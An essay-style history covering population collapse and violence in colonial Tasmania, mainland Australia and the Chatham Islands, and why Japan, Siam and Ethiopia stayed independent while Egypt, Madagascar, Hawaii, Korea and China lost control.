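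Wybalenna had rations and a doctor, but its people kept dying. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart counted 161 deaths there between 1832 and 1841, and only seven babies who lived to their first birthday. The population fell by an average of 17.4% a year, and by more than a third in 1837, when influenza arrived. The 54 women aged 15 to 44 had 15 recorded births in ten years. Keeping the population stable would have taken about four times as many births.

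In 1847 the government closed Wybalenna and moved the remaining 46 people to Oyster Cove, a damp former convict station south of Hobart. Most of them died there over the next two decades.

| Date | Aboriginal people | Who estimated or counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1803 | 3,000 to 5,000 | Jones |
| Before 1803 | about 7,000 | Ryan |
| 1824 | about 1,500 | Henry Reynolds, historian |
| 1824 | about 1,000 in the east | Clements |
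| January 1831 | at least 311 | Byard and Maxwell-Stewart |
| End of the war | about 100 in the east | Clements |
| 1847 | 46 at Wybalenna | colonial officials |

Aboriginal Tasmanians survived colonization, although newspapers called Truganini the last of them when she died in 1876. The museum in Hobart began displaying her skeleton in 1904. Fanny Cochrane Smith, another survivor of Wybalenna, was born there in 1834 and lived until 1905. She had 11 children and recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders. On the Bass Strait islands, Aboriginal women had also had families with the sealers who had bought or kidnapped them, and their descendants formed a community that still exists. Estimates of the number of Aboriginal Tasmanians today range from about 6,000 to more than 23,000, depending partly on how people establish their ancestry.

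The idea of extinction depended on counting only people with no European ancestors, a test that nobody applied to the colonists. The idea also harmed the islanders, because officials could tell them that no Aboriginal people were left to claim land. Tasmania still counts as destruction in the sense used here, since most of the Aboriginal population died and the surviving bands lost their country and way of life.

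### What killed the Tasmanians

In the east, during the war, colonists killed more Aboriginal people than disease did. Clements starts with about 1,000 people in 1824 and 100 survivors. He attributes about a third of the 900 deaths to disease, natural causes and fighting between bands, which leaves about 600 people killed by colonists. He allows that the true number could be from 400 to 1,000. Ryan estimated that 878 Aboriginal people and 201 colonists died in the conflict as a whole. The historians Murray Johnson and Ian McFarlane would add at least 400 in the north-west to Clements's total.

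Clements found almost no sign of epidemics among the eastern bands before they surrendered, only two women with catarrh in 1827. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart think disease was more widespread. They cite a severe respiratory illness that went through the colony in 1827, which a newspaper said affected Aboriginal people in the same way as Europeans. They also cite Gilbert Robertson, a settler, who said in 1829 that camps that once had 30 or 40 huts now had four or five. But years of night attacks could have shrunk the camps just as much.

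The evidence for disease is much better in the south. At Robinson's mission on Bruny Island, 22 people, more than half of those there, died between April 1829 and February 1830. A woman from west of the Huon River told the missionary James Backhouse that all her people had died, and coughed violently to show him how. After their deaths, she had made a raft and crossed the channel to Bruny Island alone.

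If Jones was right about the original population and Reynolds about 1824, the number of Tasmanians fell by between half and 70% before serious fighting began. Neither war nor these outbreaks can explain that earlier decline. Sealers had been taking women from the northern coast since the late 1790s, and they brought gonorrhoea and chlamydia, which can cause infertility. The economic historian Noel Butlin calculated that this could have cut the population by 30% by 1830. Clements accepts that infertility reduced the population by perhaps several hundred. He doubts that it had much effect in the first decade of settlement, because a large fall in births then would have caused a shortage of young adults in the late 1820s, and there was none.

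Losing land made the other causes worse. The coast had supplied most of the fat in people's diets, and settlers occupied the best estuaries first. Settlers later turned the hunting grounds into sheep runs, and lighting a fire to cook or keep warm could attract an armed party. Hungry people have fewer children and die more easily from infections and wounds. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart therefore object to treating killing and disease as rival explanations, because dispossession can raise the death rate "without a gun ever being fired". The deaths at Wybalenna support their argument, because most people there died of diseases they caught in a crowded settlement to which the government had sent them.

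There is no evidence that smallpox, which killed huge numbers of people elsewhere, reached Tasmania, yet Aboriginal Tasmanians suffered one of the worst population collapses in Australia. Their case is unusually strong evidence that colonisation could destroy a small society without a major virgin-soil epidemic (an outbreak among people with no previous exposure to the disease).

### Windschuttle and his critics

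In *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), the writer Keith Windschuttle accused Ryan, Reynolds and others of inventing or exaggerating massacres. He checked their footnotes and found some real errors, particularly in Ryan's work. He accepted only about 120 killings of Aboriginal people as plausible and put the original population at under 2,000. He argued that disease and the Tasmanians' own treatment of women caused most of the population decline. The University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) describes his view that the Aboriginal people who attacked colonists were "black bushrangers" who wanted plunder and had no concept of owning land. By his count, they killed nearly two colonists for every one of their own who was killed.

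In *Whitewash* (2003), a book of replies to Windschuttle edited by Robert Manne, Reynolds wrote that the colonial sources contain dozens, perhaps hundreds, of references to murderous attacks by frontiersmen. One of Windschuttle's supporters mocked Reynolds for giving so few examples. Clements later searched the archives and found dozens of general references to such killing, and plausible records of 348 individual deaths between 1804 and 1834.

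Windschuttle's greatest mistake was to assume that nearly all killings were recorded. Most of the killers could barely write, they acted in remote places, and the government had vaguely threatened to hang anyone who killed peaceful Aboriginal people. Officials did not even keep full records of attacks on colonists. Arthur did not ask for a list until October 1830, and most of the incidents magistrates reported were new to the government.

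The claim about plunder also fails for the early years. According to the University of Tasmania, 12 Aboriginal attacks killed 12 Europeans in 1824, and only one of the attacks involved plunder. Raids for flour became common later in the decade, when the hunting grounds were disappearing. Windschuttle's low population estimate doesn't help his argument much either, because even 120 killings would be 6% of a population of only 2,000.

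The totals given by Windschuttle's critics are also estimates, and their weak point is the number of Aboriginal people alive in 1824. Clements based his figure of 1,000 partly on sightings of bands, huts and smoke. If there were 700, then 600 people died, and Clements's method would give about 400 killings, which is still more than three times Windschuttle's count.

### The argument over genocide

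The 1948 UN Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts include killing members of the group, imposing living conditions meant to destroy it, and taking away its children. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, regarded Tasmania as an example of genocide.

Historians now disagree mostly about intent. Reynolds argued in *An Indelible Stain?* (2001) that many settlers wanted extermination but the British government did not. His title comes from a letter in which George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned Arthur that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave such a stain on the government's reputation. Reynolds found little evidence that Arthur wanted more than to defeat the Tasmanians and take their land. Clements goes further and argues that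 most settlers had no ideological wish to wipe out a race either, and that they killed out of fear, revenge or lust during a war.

Benjamin Madley concluded in *From Terror to Genocide* (2008) that the events meet the UN definition of genocide, and he traced much of the violence to the brutality of the convict system. In *The Last Man* (2014), Tom Lawson put more of the blame on the British government. He argued that ministers approved the colony's expansion, the use of force and then the removals, and that the destruction of the Tasmanians resulted from those policies. He called the attempt to remake the survivors on Flinders Island cultural genocide.

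Part of the dispute comes from what people understand "genocide" to mean. Moses (2008), in *Moving the Genocide Debate Beyond the History Wars*, objects that Australians treat genocide as another name for the Holocaust, so anything less centrally organised seems not to qualify. He proposes seeing colonial genocide as an extreme form of counter-insurgency, driven by fears about security as much as by racism. This fits Tasmania well, because settlers there called most loudly for extermination when Aboriginal attacks were at their height.

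As Lawson argues, the government chose to keep expanding after it knew the consequences, though Reynolds is right that it did not want the Tasmanians dead. Tasmania counts as a case of destruction whichever legal label applies, but it shows that a government can almost wipe out a people while repeatedly ordering its officials to spare them.

### The mainland

Estimates of the mainland Aboriginal population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million. By most counts, fewer than 100,000 Aboriginal people remained by the early twentieth century. Introduced disease caused many of the deaths. The number of people colonists killed is much less certain than in Tasmania because the frontier was so large and lasted until the 1920s.

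Ryan led a University of Newcastle project to map every frontier massacre for which her team could find evidence, defining a massacre as the killing of six or more people. She died in April 2024, and the university says in *Australia's frontier violence exposed* that the research has ended. The university's *Statistics* lists 426 massacres. Colonists killed 10,758 Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people in these massacres, and Aboriginal attackers killed 160 colonists in 13 of them. Police, soldiers or other agents of the state took part in just over half of the 426.

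More than half of the massacres happened after 1860, mainly in the north. These later massacres killed an average of 30 people each, compared with 22 in the earlier ones. This may be partly because breech-loading and repeating rifles had replaced muskets by then. The totals are minimums, because they leave out smaller killings and any massacre that left no evidence. The map records 478 victims in Tasmania, a little over half of Ryan's own estimate for the Black War.

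The gap between recorded and estimated deaths is far wider in Queensland, where the map lists 3,306 Aboriginal victims. In *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014) tried to estimate the unrecorded deaths. They focused on the Native Police, a government force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers. They worked out the number of clashes from the number of camps, how long each lasted and how often patrols went out, then used surviving body counts to estimate the deaths. Their estimate was about 41,000 for 1859 to 1897. Including killings by settlers and extending the period brought the total to about 65,180, according to Triple A's *Raymond Evans*.

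Archaeologists have since argued that even this estimate is too low. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen assumed that camps lasted an average of seven years, but The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland* puts the average at 13. If nothing else in the calculation changed, that would raise the estimate from 41,000 to about 76,000.

Finnane and Richards (2024), in *Speculating about genocide*, reject this kind of calculation. They find errors in the counting and arithmetic, and argue that the surviving records are a biased sample. A patrol that killed a dozen people was more likely to leave a record than one that found nobody, so applying the known death tolls to every patrol overestimates the total. They recommend detailed local studies instead of a total for the whole colony.

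Their criticism is strong enough to rule out treating 65,180 as a count, but it does not make the map's 3,306 a good estimate. Richards himself describes the violent elimination of Aboriginal resistance as the sole purpose of the Native Police in the Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars*, and notes that many deaths went unrecorded. The true figure is probably well above 3,306, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is closer to 10,000 or to 60,000.

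On the mainland, some peoples in the south-east lost nearly everyone within a generation, while others in the northern and central deserts kept their languages and much of their land into the twentieth century. A dataset that counts Australia as a single case therefore hides most of the variation.

### The Moriori of the Chatham Islands

Non-European colonisers did this too. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, and descended from the same Polynesian settlers as the Māori. Their islands were too cold for the crops their ancestors had grown, so they lived by fishing, sealing and gathering. According to tradition, an early chief named Nunuku had forbidden killing, and men settled quarrels with a ritual fight that stopped when someone drew blood.

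In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived in the Chatham Islands with muskets, in two voyages on a European ship. Other Māori armed with muskets had earlier driven them from their homeland, and they had heard that the Chathams had plenty of food and people who did not fight. The roughly 1,700 Moriori living there outnumbered them by nearly two to one.

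The Moriori held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to resist, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law still applied, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The Māori were already walking the land to claim it. They killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. One of the Māori later told a court that they had taken possession in accordance with their customs.

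Far more Moriori died in slavery over the following years than in the first attacks. European diseases killed some, and others died of overwork or what the survivors called despair. Their masters also forbade them to marry one another, so few children were born. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Britain had annexed the islands 20 years earlier, but its officials did not end the slavery until about 1863. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga.

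Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made the Māori invasion of the Moriori famous as a natural experiment, because two branches of one people had developed in different environments and then met. Diamond stressed that the Māori came from a crowded farming society with long experience of war. That explains their skill and organisation, but the muskets and the ship came from Europeans, who had been trading with them for only a few decades. We also can't tell how much the weapons mattered, because the Moriori decided not to fight.

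As in Tasmania, people later said that the Moriori had died out. Tommy Solomon, whom many called the last Moriori of unmixed descent, died in 1933, but he had children, and about a thousand New Zealanders now identify as Moriori. In 2020 the Moriori signed a settlement with the New Zealand government that included an agreed account of the invasion and the slavery that followed.

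## How did Japan, Siam and Ethiopia keep their independence?

In 1914 Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and Ethiopia still had their own rulers. Unlike the Tasmanian bands, these three states collected taxes, found foreigners willing to sell them weapons and could play one empire against another. To differing degrees, all three also practised what historians call defensive modernisation, adopting foreign weapons, law and administration to stay independent. Egypt, Madagascar, Hawaii and Korea tried this too but lost their independence, so reform alone can't explain why these three kept theirs.

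### Japan, 1853–1911

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy anchored four warships near Edo (now Tokyo) and delivered a letter asking Japan to open its ports. The shogun, a military ruler who governed in the emperor's name, had inherited a policy of keeping nearly all Westerners out but had no navy that could stop Perry. Perry returned in early 1854 with a larger fleet and, according to DPLA's *Commodore Perry's Expedition to Japan*, 1,600 men. The shogun's officials then signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships that needed supplies.

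Japan signed the unequal treaties in 1858. Townsend Harris, the American consul, used reports of British attacks on China to press Japanese officials for more concessions. His treaty opened further ports to trade, fixed Japan's tariffs and gave Americans extraterritoriality, the right to be tried under their own country's law (Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, 1999, *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties*). Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands obtained similar treaties the same year. In 1866 the Western powers pushed most import duties down to 5%; the usual rate elsewhere was 20%, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Treaty Ports*.

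Japan still fared better than it might have. Britain had the strongest navy in the region, but Cortazzi and colleagues point out that it cared much more about China and that British merchants expected little from trade with Japan. Ministers in London told their representatives not to threaten force. Harris's treaty allowed Japan to buy American warships and munitions, and the Civil War then kept the United States busy from 1861 to 1865.

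Western fleets attacked two of Japan's semi-independent domains. In 1863 the British bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma, after Satsuma samurai killed a British merchant. In 1864 ships from four countries destroyed the coastal guns of Chōshū. Both domains responded by buying Western arms and sending young men to study in Britain. In 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogun and formed a new government under the young emperor Meiji.

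That government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced compulsory schooling, conscription and a cash land tax over the next two years. It ended the samurai's hereditary pay in 1876, and in 1877 its conscripts defeated a samurai revolt in Satsuma. Many other samurai became officers, policemen, teachers or officials, so people who might have fought the reforms earned a living from them. Yamada (2021) calls this "elite redeployment" in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*.

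In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) argue that Japan reformed so much faster than China because leaders of a state that has dominated its region for centuries find it hard to believe its methods have failed. Japan had long been less powerful than China, and its leaders took less pride in the old ways. That probably explains why so many of them were willing to change. But they did not all agree, and it took a civil war to remove those who wanted to keep the shogun.

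Japan took much longer to get rid of the treaties. A conference in Tokyo in 1886 produced a draft agreement under which mixed courts would try cases involving foreigners, but strong popular opposition defeated it, according to American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan*. In July 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan, the other powers followed, and extraterritoriality ended in 1899. Britain probably agreed mainly because of Japan's new legal codes and its own worries about Russia. It was not responding to a Japanese victory, since it signed just before Japan went to war with China. Japan gained control of its tariffs only in 1911, after it had beaten Russia in war and become Britain's ally.

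Japanese farmers paid for much of this through the land tax, and the civil wars of 1868 and 1877 killed roughly 20,000 people. Japan's neighbours also suffered. In 1876, twenty-two years after Perry's treaty, Japan sent warships to Korea and imposed an unequal treaty of its own. It took Taiwan from China in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910.

### Siam, 1855–1909

King Mongkut of Siam had watched Britain defeat Burma and China, and he preferred to negotiate before anyone attacked him. In 1855 he received the British envoy Sir John Bowring with cigars and wine and spoke to him in English. The Bowring Treaty limited Siam's import duties to 3% and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. These terms were about as bad as Japan's, but Siam had not lost a war and did not give up any land.

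Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn took full control in 1873. Until then the king's authority had faded with distance from Bangkok, and many outlying rulers paid tribute to more than one overlord. Chulalongkorn put salaried officials in charge of provinces with fixed borders. He also built a standing army, opened schools, gradually abolished slavery and hired a Belgian lawyer, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, as his general adviser.

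Hopper, in *Why Thailand was never colonized*, argues that these reforms protected Siam partly by making it look civilised to Europeans, which took away their usual excuse for conquest. But King Mindon of Burma also built telegraph lines and modern schools, and Britain annexed the rest of his kingdom in 1885, seven years after his death. Hopper replies that Burma reformed too late, when Britain was already committed to taking it. If so, looking civilised helped only where no empire had yet committed to conquest.

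France had conquered Vietnam and in 1893 pressed Siam for the land east of the Mekong River, most of present-day Laos. Siam had expected this. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) found that in late 1892 Siamese diplomats asked Britain for a modified kind of protectorate and then for a treaty of protection, and that Britain refused both. In April 1893 the Foreign Office told them that Siam was too weak to stop the French and should give in "and save the rest".

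On 13 July 1893 two French gunboats fought their way past the fort at Paknam and anchored in Bangkok. France then demanded the east bank of the Mekong and blockaded the coast until Siam accepted. Siam also paid an indemnity and withdrew its troops from a strip 25 kilometres wide on the west bank.

Britain had let this happen, but it did not want France to go further. *The French Expansion Westwards into Southeast Asia* quotes the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, as saying that British ships carried 93% of Bangkok's shipping trade by value. French rule would have put high tariffs on that trade and a French army on the border of British Burma. Siam was therefore more useful to Britain as a buffer state, a weak country that keeps the armies of two stronger neighbours apart.

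The Siamese used the rivalry between Britain and France as best they could. In July 1894 the British chargé d'affaires in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for a French protectorate. Jeshurun thinks the Foreign Office had reason to suspect the Siamese of feeding him such stories. The report alarmed the new foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, into reconsidering British policy. He listed three options: abandon Siam to France and take the Malay peninsula, guarantee Siam's independence jointly with France, or set up a British protectorate, which would need a large army. He preferred the joint guarantee. In 1895 he had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy a small disputed state on the upper Mekong so that Britain would have something to trade for the guarantee.

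Britain and France signed a weaker agreement in January 1896. Each promised not to send forces into the central river valleys around Bangkok without the other's consent, but neither promised to defend the valleys against anyone else. In a published despatch, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, the British prime minister explained that the two governments had chosen this area because it mattered to Britain's commercial interests, and insisted that Siam's title to the rest of the kingdom was just as good. Within weeks, the Siamese tested this claim by advertising in English newspapers for Englishmen to serve as officials near the French border. The Foreign Office told them it would not allow this.

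Siam kept losing land outside the protected area. In 1907 it gave France three western Cambodian provinces, and France gave up jurisdiction over its Asian subjects in Siam. In 1909 Siam gave Britain four Malay states. Hopper puts the losses from 1893 to 1909 at around 40% of Siam's territory. *Western Imperialism and Defensive Underdevelopment of Property Rights Institutions in Siam* (2016) cites an estimate of 456,000 square kilometres, nearly half of what Bangkok had claimed in 1850. Much of this land belonged to Lao, Khmer and Malay peoples whom Siam had brought under its control, so they went from one foreign ruler to another.

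Staying independent also held back Siam's economy. The same article argues that the unequal treaties discouraged Siam from creating modern land rights, which foreigners outside its legal control could have used to buy up rural land. The government avoided foreign debt for similar reasons, so it had to pay for railways and irrigation out of current revenue. It could not raise more by increasing import duties, because the 3% limit lasted until the 1920s. A count taken in 1914 would therefore have to class Siam as semi-colonial, although most lists of countries that escaped colonisation include it.

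### Ethiopia, 1889–1941

Menelik II, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, relied much more on buying guns than on reforming the state. As king of Shewa, in central Ethiopia, he had been acquiring rifles from French and Italian suppliers for years. He paid for them partly with ivory, gold, coffee and the proceeds of the slave trade, much of which came from lands he was conquering to the south. The rifles helped him conquer more land, which paid for more rifles, much as Bengal's taxes had paid for the East India Company's armies.

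Italy, which held a strip of the Red Sea coast, hoped to make Menelik a client. In May 1889 the two sides signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Amharic and Italian. The Amharic text of Article 17 allowed Menelik to use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers, but the Italian text required him to. On that basis Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik protested when he found out and renounced the treaty in 1893, and Italy invaded two years later.

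By February 1896 both armies were running out of food near the northern town of Adwa. Rome was pressing the Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, to attack, and on the night of 29 February he sent his columns through the mountains with poor maps. The columns lost touch with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately the next day, killing or capturing more than half of Baratieri's men. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept Eritrea, its colony on the coast.

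The weapons gap at Adwa was small. Most of Menelik's soldiers had rifles, and he had nearly as many cannon as the Italians. By the time Italy invaded again in 1935, the gap had become enormous, as the battle of Amba Aradam shows:

| | Adwa, 1896 | Amba Aradam, 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian forces | 14,500 to 17,800 men, 56 cannon | 70,000 men, 280 cannon, 170 aircraft |
| Ethiopian forces | 73,000 to 100,000 men, about 40 cannon | 80,000 men, 18 cannon |
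| Italian losses | about 6,000 killed, 3,865 captured | about 800 killed or wounded |
| Ethiopian losses | 3,900 to 7,000 killed | about 6,000 killed, 12,000 wounded |

Imported rifles had kept Ethiopia independent for 40 years, but it had not built the industry or the trained army needed to keep up. Some Ethiopian intellectuals wanted to follow Japan's example, and the constitution of 1931 borrowed from the Japanese one. *Survey of Ethiopia's Survival* (2023) discusses their critics, including the historian Bahru Zewde, who thought the social and technological gap between the two countries made this unrealistic. *Survey of Ethiopia's Survival* replies that these critics misunderstand Japan, which reformed to keep colonisers out and had no wish to become Western. This is a fair point about motives, but Ethiopia had the same motive and lacked Japan's tax revenue and large literate population.

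Ethiopia's diplomacy failed as well. In 1896 France and Russia had been glad to see Italy stopped, and Russia had sent Menelik advisers and arms. In 1935 France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and its foreign minister, Pierre Laval, let Mussolini believe that France would not oppose him in Ethiopia. The Italians used poison gas, took Addis Ababa in May 1936 and ruled until British-led forces and Ethiopian fighters drove them out in 1941.

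In the south, Menelik's armies conquered Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897, killing and enslaving large numbers of people. Many of the survivors had to work for northern soldiers and landlords. Ethiopia, like Japan, therefore counts both as a society that kept its independence and as one that conquered others.

### Four reformers that lost

Egypt began modernizing earlier than any of these three. Muhammad Ali, who governed it from 1805, nominally under the Ottoman sultan, built factories and a conscript army of more than 100,000 men. He used the army against the sultan, and in 1840–41 Britain and its allies forced him to pull back and cut it to 18,000. His grandson Ismail borrowed heavily for railways, canals and palaces. Egypt's debt rose from about £3 million in 1863 to around £90 million in 1876, when the country could no longer pay and European creditors took control of its finances.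 A movement led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi, challenged that control, and Britain invaded in 1882 to put the movement down.

The Merina kingdom, which ruled most of Madagascar, had an army that British instructors had helped to train, a written legal code and a large network of mission schools. France fought the kingdom from 1883 to 1885 and made it pay 10 million francs, which the kingdom borrowed from a Paris bank against its customs revenue. In 1890 Britain recognised a French protectorate over Madagascar, and France accepted a British one over Zanzibar. France sent about 15,000 soldiers to enforce its claim in 1895. Fever killed nearly 6,000 of them and combat only about 25. Forced labour and conscription had made the Merina government so unpopular that many of its soldiers did not want to fight.

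Hawaii looked even better by European standards, with a constitution from 1840 and high literacy. In 1843 Britain and France jointly promised never to take possession of it, but the United States did not join them. Introduced diseases killed most Native Hawaiians, and by 1890 Native Hawaiians made up less than half of the islands' population. American settlers and their descendants controlled the sugar industry, which sold almost all its output to the United States. In 1887 an armed settler group forced the king to sign away most of his power. In 1893 another group overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while 162 American sailors and marines stood nearby, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

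Korea began to reform after Japan forced it to open its ports in 1876. It sent missions abroad and hired foreign instructors, but its court split between factions that looked to China, Japan or Russia for support. Japanese troops seized the palace in 1894 and installed a reforming government, which led many Koreans to see reform as a tool of Japan. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, which left no neighbour able to restrain it. It made Korea a protectorate that same year. Haym and Motin limit their theory to states large enough to become great powers, because a weaker state, such as Korea in those years, might reform and still not survive.

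### What separated the survivors

| State | Foreign debt | Rival powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Two modest loans in the 1870s, then none until the late 1890s | Several, none of which wanted to conquer it | Independent |
| Siam | None until 1905 | Britain and France each wanted to keep the other out | Independent, with about half its claimed territory |
| Ethiopia | One small Italian loan, which it repaid | France and Russia supplied arms | Independent until 1936 |
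| Egypt | About £90 million by 1876 | France stood aside in 1882 | British occupation, 1882 |
| Madagascar | Loan to pay a war indemnity | Britain gave France a free hand | French annexation, 1896 |
| Hawaii | Modest, but it depended on the American sugar market | Britain and France did not intervene | American annexation, 1898 |
| Korea | Small until Japan took control | Japan defeated China and Russia | Japanese annexation, 1910 |

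Debt was dangerous because it gave foreigners a legal reason to take over a state's revenue. Japan, Siam and Ethiopia all avoided large foreign debts while they were weak. Japan did borrow heavily for its war with Russia, but by then it could defend itself. Low debt was not enough to keep a state independent, though, since Hawaii and Korea also had low debt and lost their independence.

Rivalry among empires explains more, particularly for Siam, which could not have beaten Britain or France. Rivalry protected a country only while the empires had more to gain from blocking one another than from making a deal. Britain and France bargained over Siam in 1896, as they had over Madagascar in 1890. Siam came out better because it lay between their colonies and because British merchants already dominated its trade. In 1905 Britain and the United States accepted Japan's control of Korea partly to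 protect their own interests elsewhere in Asia.

Nepal and Afghanistan also benefited from their location, and their mountains made them expensive to occupy. Nepal lost about a third of its territory to the East India Company in 1816, but it kept its own government and supplied Britain with soldiers. Afghan fighters destroyed a British army retreating from Kabul in 1842. Britain later settled for control of Afghanistan's foreign policy, which it held until 1919, and this kept a buffer between India and the Russian Empire.

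Distance helped Japan, since no Western power could easily send a large army there. It didn't protect Hawaii, where the people who overthrew the monarchy already lived on the islands, or Korea, which was close to its conqueror, Japan. Distance also gave Japan time. It had 41 years between Perry's arrival and its war with China, while Korea had 29 between its first unequal treaty and the Japanese protectorate. But Hawaii and Egypt had more time than Japan and lost their independence anyway. In its 41 years, Japan could send students and officials to the stronger countries to learn how they worked. Whether humanity could learn from AI in a similar way is a separate question.

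With only seven cases and at least five possible causes, it is easy to find an explanation that fits every case in hindsight. Because historians know that Siam survived and Madagascar fell, they look for wisdom in Siam's kings and weakness in Madagascar's army. Chenpitayaton (2014), in *Culture and Defensive Modernization in Thailand, 1855-1932*, warns against writing Siam's history as a national success story. Some of the survivors nearly failed. Kimberley considered abandoning Siam in 1894, and if he had done so, Chulalongkorn's schools and law courts would probably now seem as futile as Mindon's. At Adwa, Menelik was so short of food that he might have had to withdraw within days if Baratieri had stayed where he was.

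## What happened to China and the Ottoman Empire, which were never colonised?

No foreign power ever governed the whole of China or the Ottoman Empire, but each lost wars and outlying territory, and foreigners came to control its tariffs, much of its revenue and the law that applied to foreign residents. Siam, which was much smaller, was in a similar position. In 1914 it had its own king but could not raise its import duties above 3%. Turkey, the Ottoman Empire's main successor, got rid of most of the foreign controls on it in 1923, and China did so by 1943.

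A government can lose control in steps, none of which looks like conquest. After a defeat, it signs a treaty that fixes its import duties at 5%. The next time it needs money, it can't raise those duties, so it borrows abroad and pledges a tax as security. If it falls behind on the loan, the lenders ask for their own officials to collect the tax. The treaty is hard to change because its most-favoured-nation clause gives each treaty power any privilege that another has, so if one power insists on the old tariff, all of them can claim it. The government still commands an army and sends ambassadors, but it can make fewer decisions.

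### China, 1839–1943

Before 1842 Western merchants could trade by sea only at Guangzhou (Canton), through a group of licensed Chinese merchants. The British paid for much of their tea with Indian opium, which was illegal in China. In 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and Britain sent a fleet. The Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 opened five ports, gave Britain Hong Kong and made China pay 21 million silver dollars. Agreements in 1843 set most duties at around 5% and put British subjects under the legal jurisdiction of their own consuls. The United States and France obtained similar terms the next year.

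Britain fought China again from 1856 to 1860, this time alongside France. Their troops captured Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The settlement opened more ports, legalised the opium trade and let foreign diplomats live in the capital.

In the larger treaty ports, foreigners governed their own districts and ran their own courts. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* counts 26 British, 18 American and 18 French courts in China around 1926. In 1907, an American court tried Henry Demenil, who had killed a Tibetan Buddhist lama in Yunnan. The judge attributed Demenil's nerves partly to the thin mountain air and acquitted him, relying on Demenil's own diary, which described the killing as unintentional.

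Foreign control of China's customs began almost by accident. Rebels seized Shanghai in 1853 and the customs house stopped working. The following year, the local Chinese official and three foreign consuls agreed to let foreign inspectors assess the duties, and the arrangement spread to the other treaty ports. The historian Horowitz describes the resulting Maritime Customs Service as a foreign-led part of the Chinese government. Robert Hart, from Ulster, ran it from 1863 to 1911. According to *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China*, the service also came to handle lighthouses, quarantine, anti-piracy patrols and the post.

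The service enforced a tariff that China could not change, but it also gave Beijing a dependable income. The Directory and Chronicle (1903), a yearbook for foreign residents, estimated the government's recorded revenue at 77 million taels (a tael was a little over an ounce of silver). It described customs as the only source of revenue with any capacity to grow, because officials kept so much of the other taxes. Customs then brought in about 25 million taels a year, roughly a third of the total. Until 1911 Hart's staff only assessed the duties, and Chinese officials banked the money. During the revolution that year, his successor took charge of the money too, and paid foreign creditors first.

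China owed foreigners little until it lost a war to Japan in 1895 and had to borrow to pay an indemnity of more than 200 million taels. In 1900 the court backed the Boxers, a movement that was attacking missionaries and Chinese Christians, and declared war on the foreign powers. Troops from eight countries took Beijing. The 1901 peace terms allowed foreign garrisons in the capital and imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels, nearly six years of recorded revenue, payable with interest over 39 years. The terms, reprinted in the Directory and Chronicle (1911), pledged the customs revenue left after earlier loans and required monthly payments to a commission. China also pledged the salt tax, and in 1913 it accepted foreign co-management of that tax in return for another loan.

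*Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925* (Chang and Kao, 2023) argues that the Boxer indemnity forced the Chinese government to change how it behaved. The indemnity also gave individual powers leverage over unrelated matters. In 1922 the powers promised China a conference on raising its tariff. France held up the conference until 1925 while demanding its share of the indemnity in gold francs rather than depreciated paper ones.

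China regained control of its tariffs between 1928 and 1930. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in January 1943, but by then Japan had occupied Shanghai and most of the other treaty ports, and the courts had stopped sitting.

### The Taiping war and foreign harm

China's worst disaster of the nineteenth century was the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in which the rebels held Nanjing from 1853 to 1864. Their leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations and believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. Estimates of the dead usually run from 20 to 30 million, most of them from hunger and disease. By comparison, Chinese forces lost perhaps 20,000 men killed and wounded in the First Opium War.

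*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) treats the Taiping rebellion as evidence of the strain that foreign pressure put on Chinese society. Some evidence supports this. The rebellion's leader, Hong Xiuquan, took his Christianity from missionary tracts, and porters and boatmen around Guangzhou lost their work when Shanghai opened to foreign trade. But China's population had more than doubled since 1700, with no matching growth in farmland or government posts. The government had also needed eight years, from 1796 to 1804, to put down the White Lotus rebellion, long before the Opium War. Contact probably made the Taiping war more likely or more severe, but most of its causes were domestic.

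Foreigners later helped the dynasty to win. Dean's *British Informal Empire* (1976) describes the Ever Victorious Army, a Chinese force under foreign officers that protected the area around Shanghai. Its last commander was Charles Gordon, on leave from the British Army. Gallagher and Robinson write that the British government found China's weakness embarrassing and tried to prop up the Chinese government, since its collapse would have been bad for trade.

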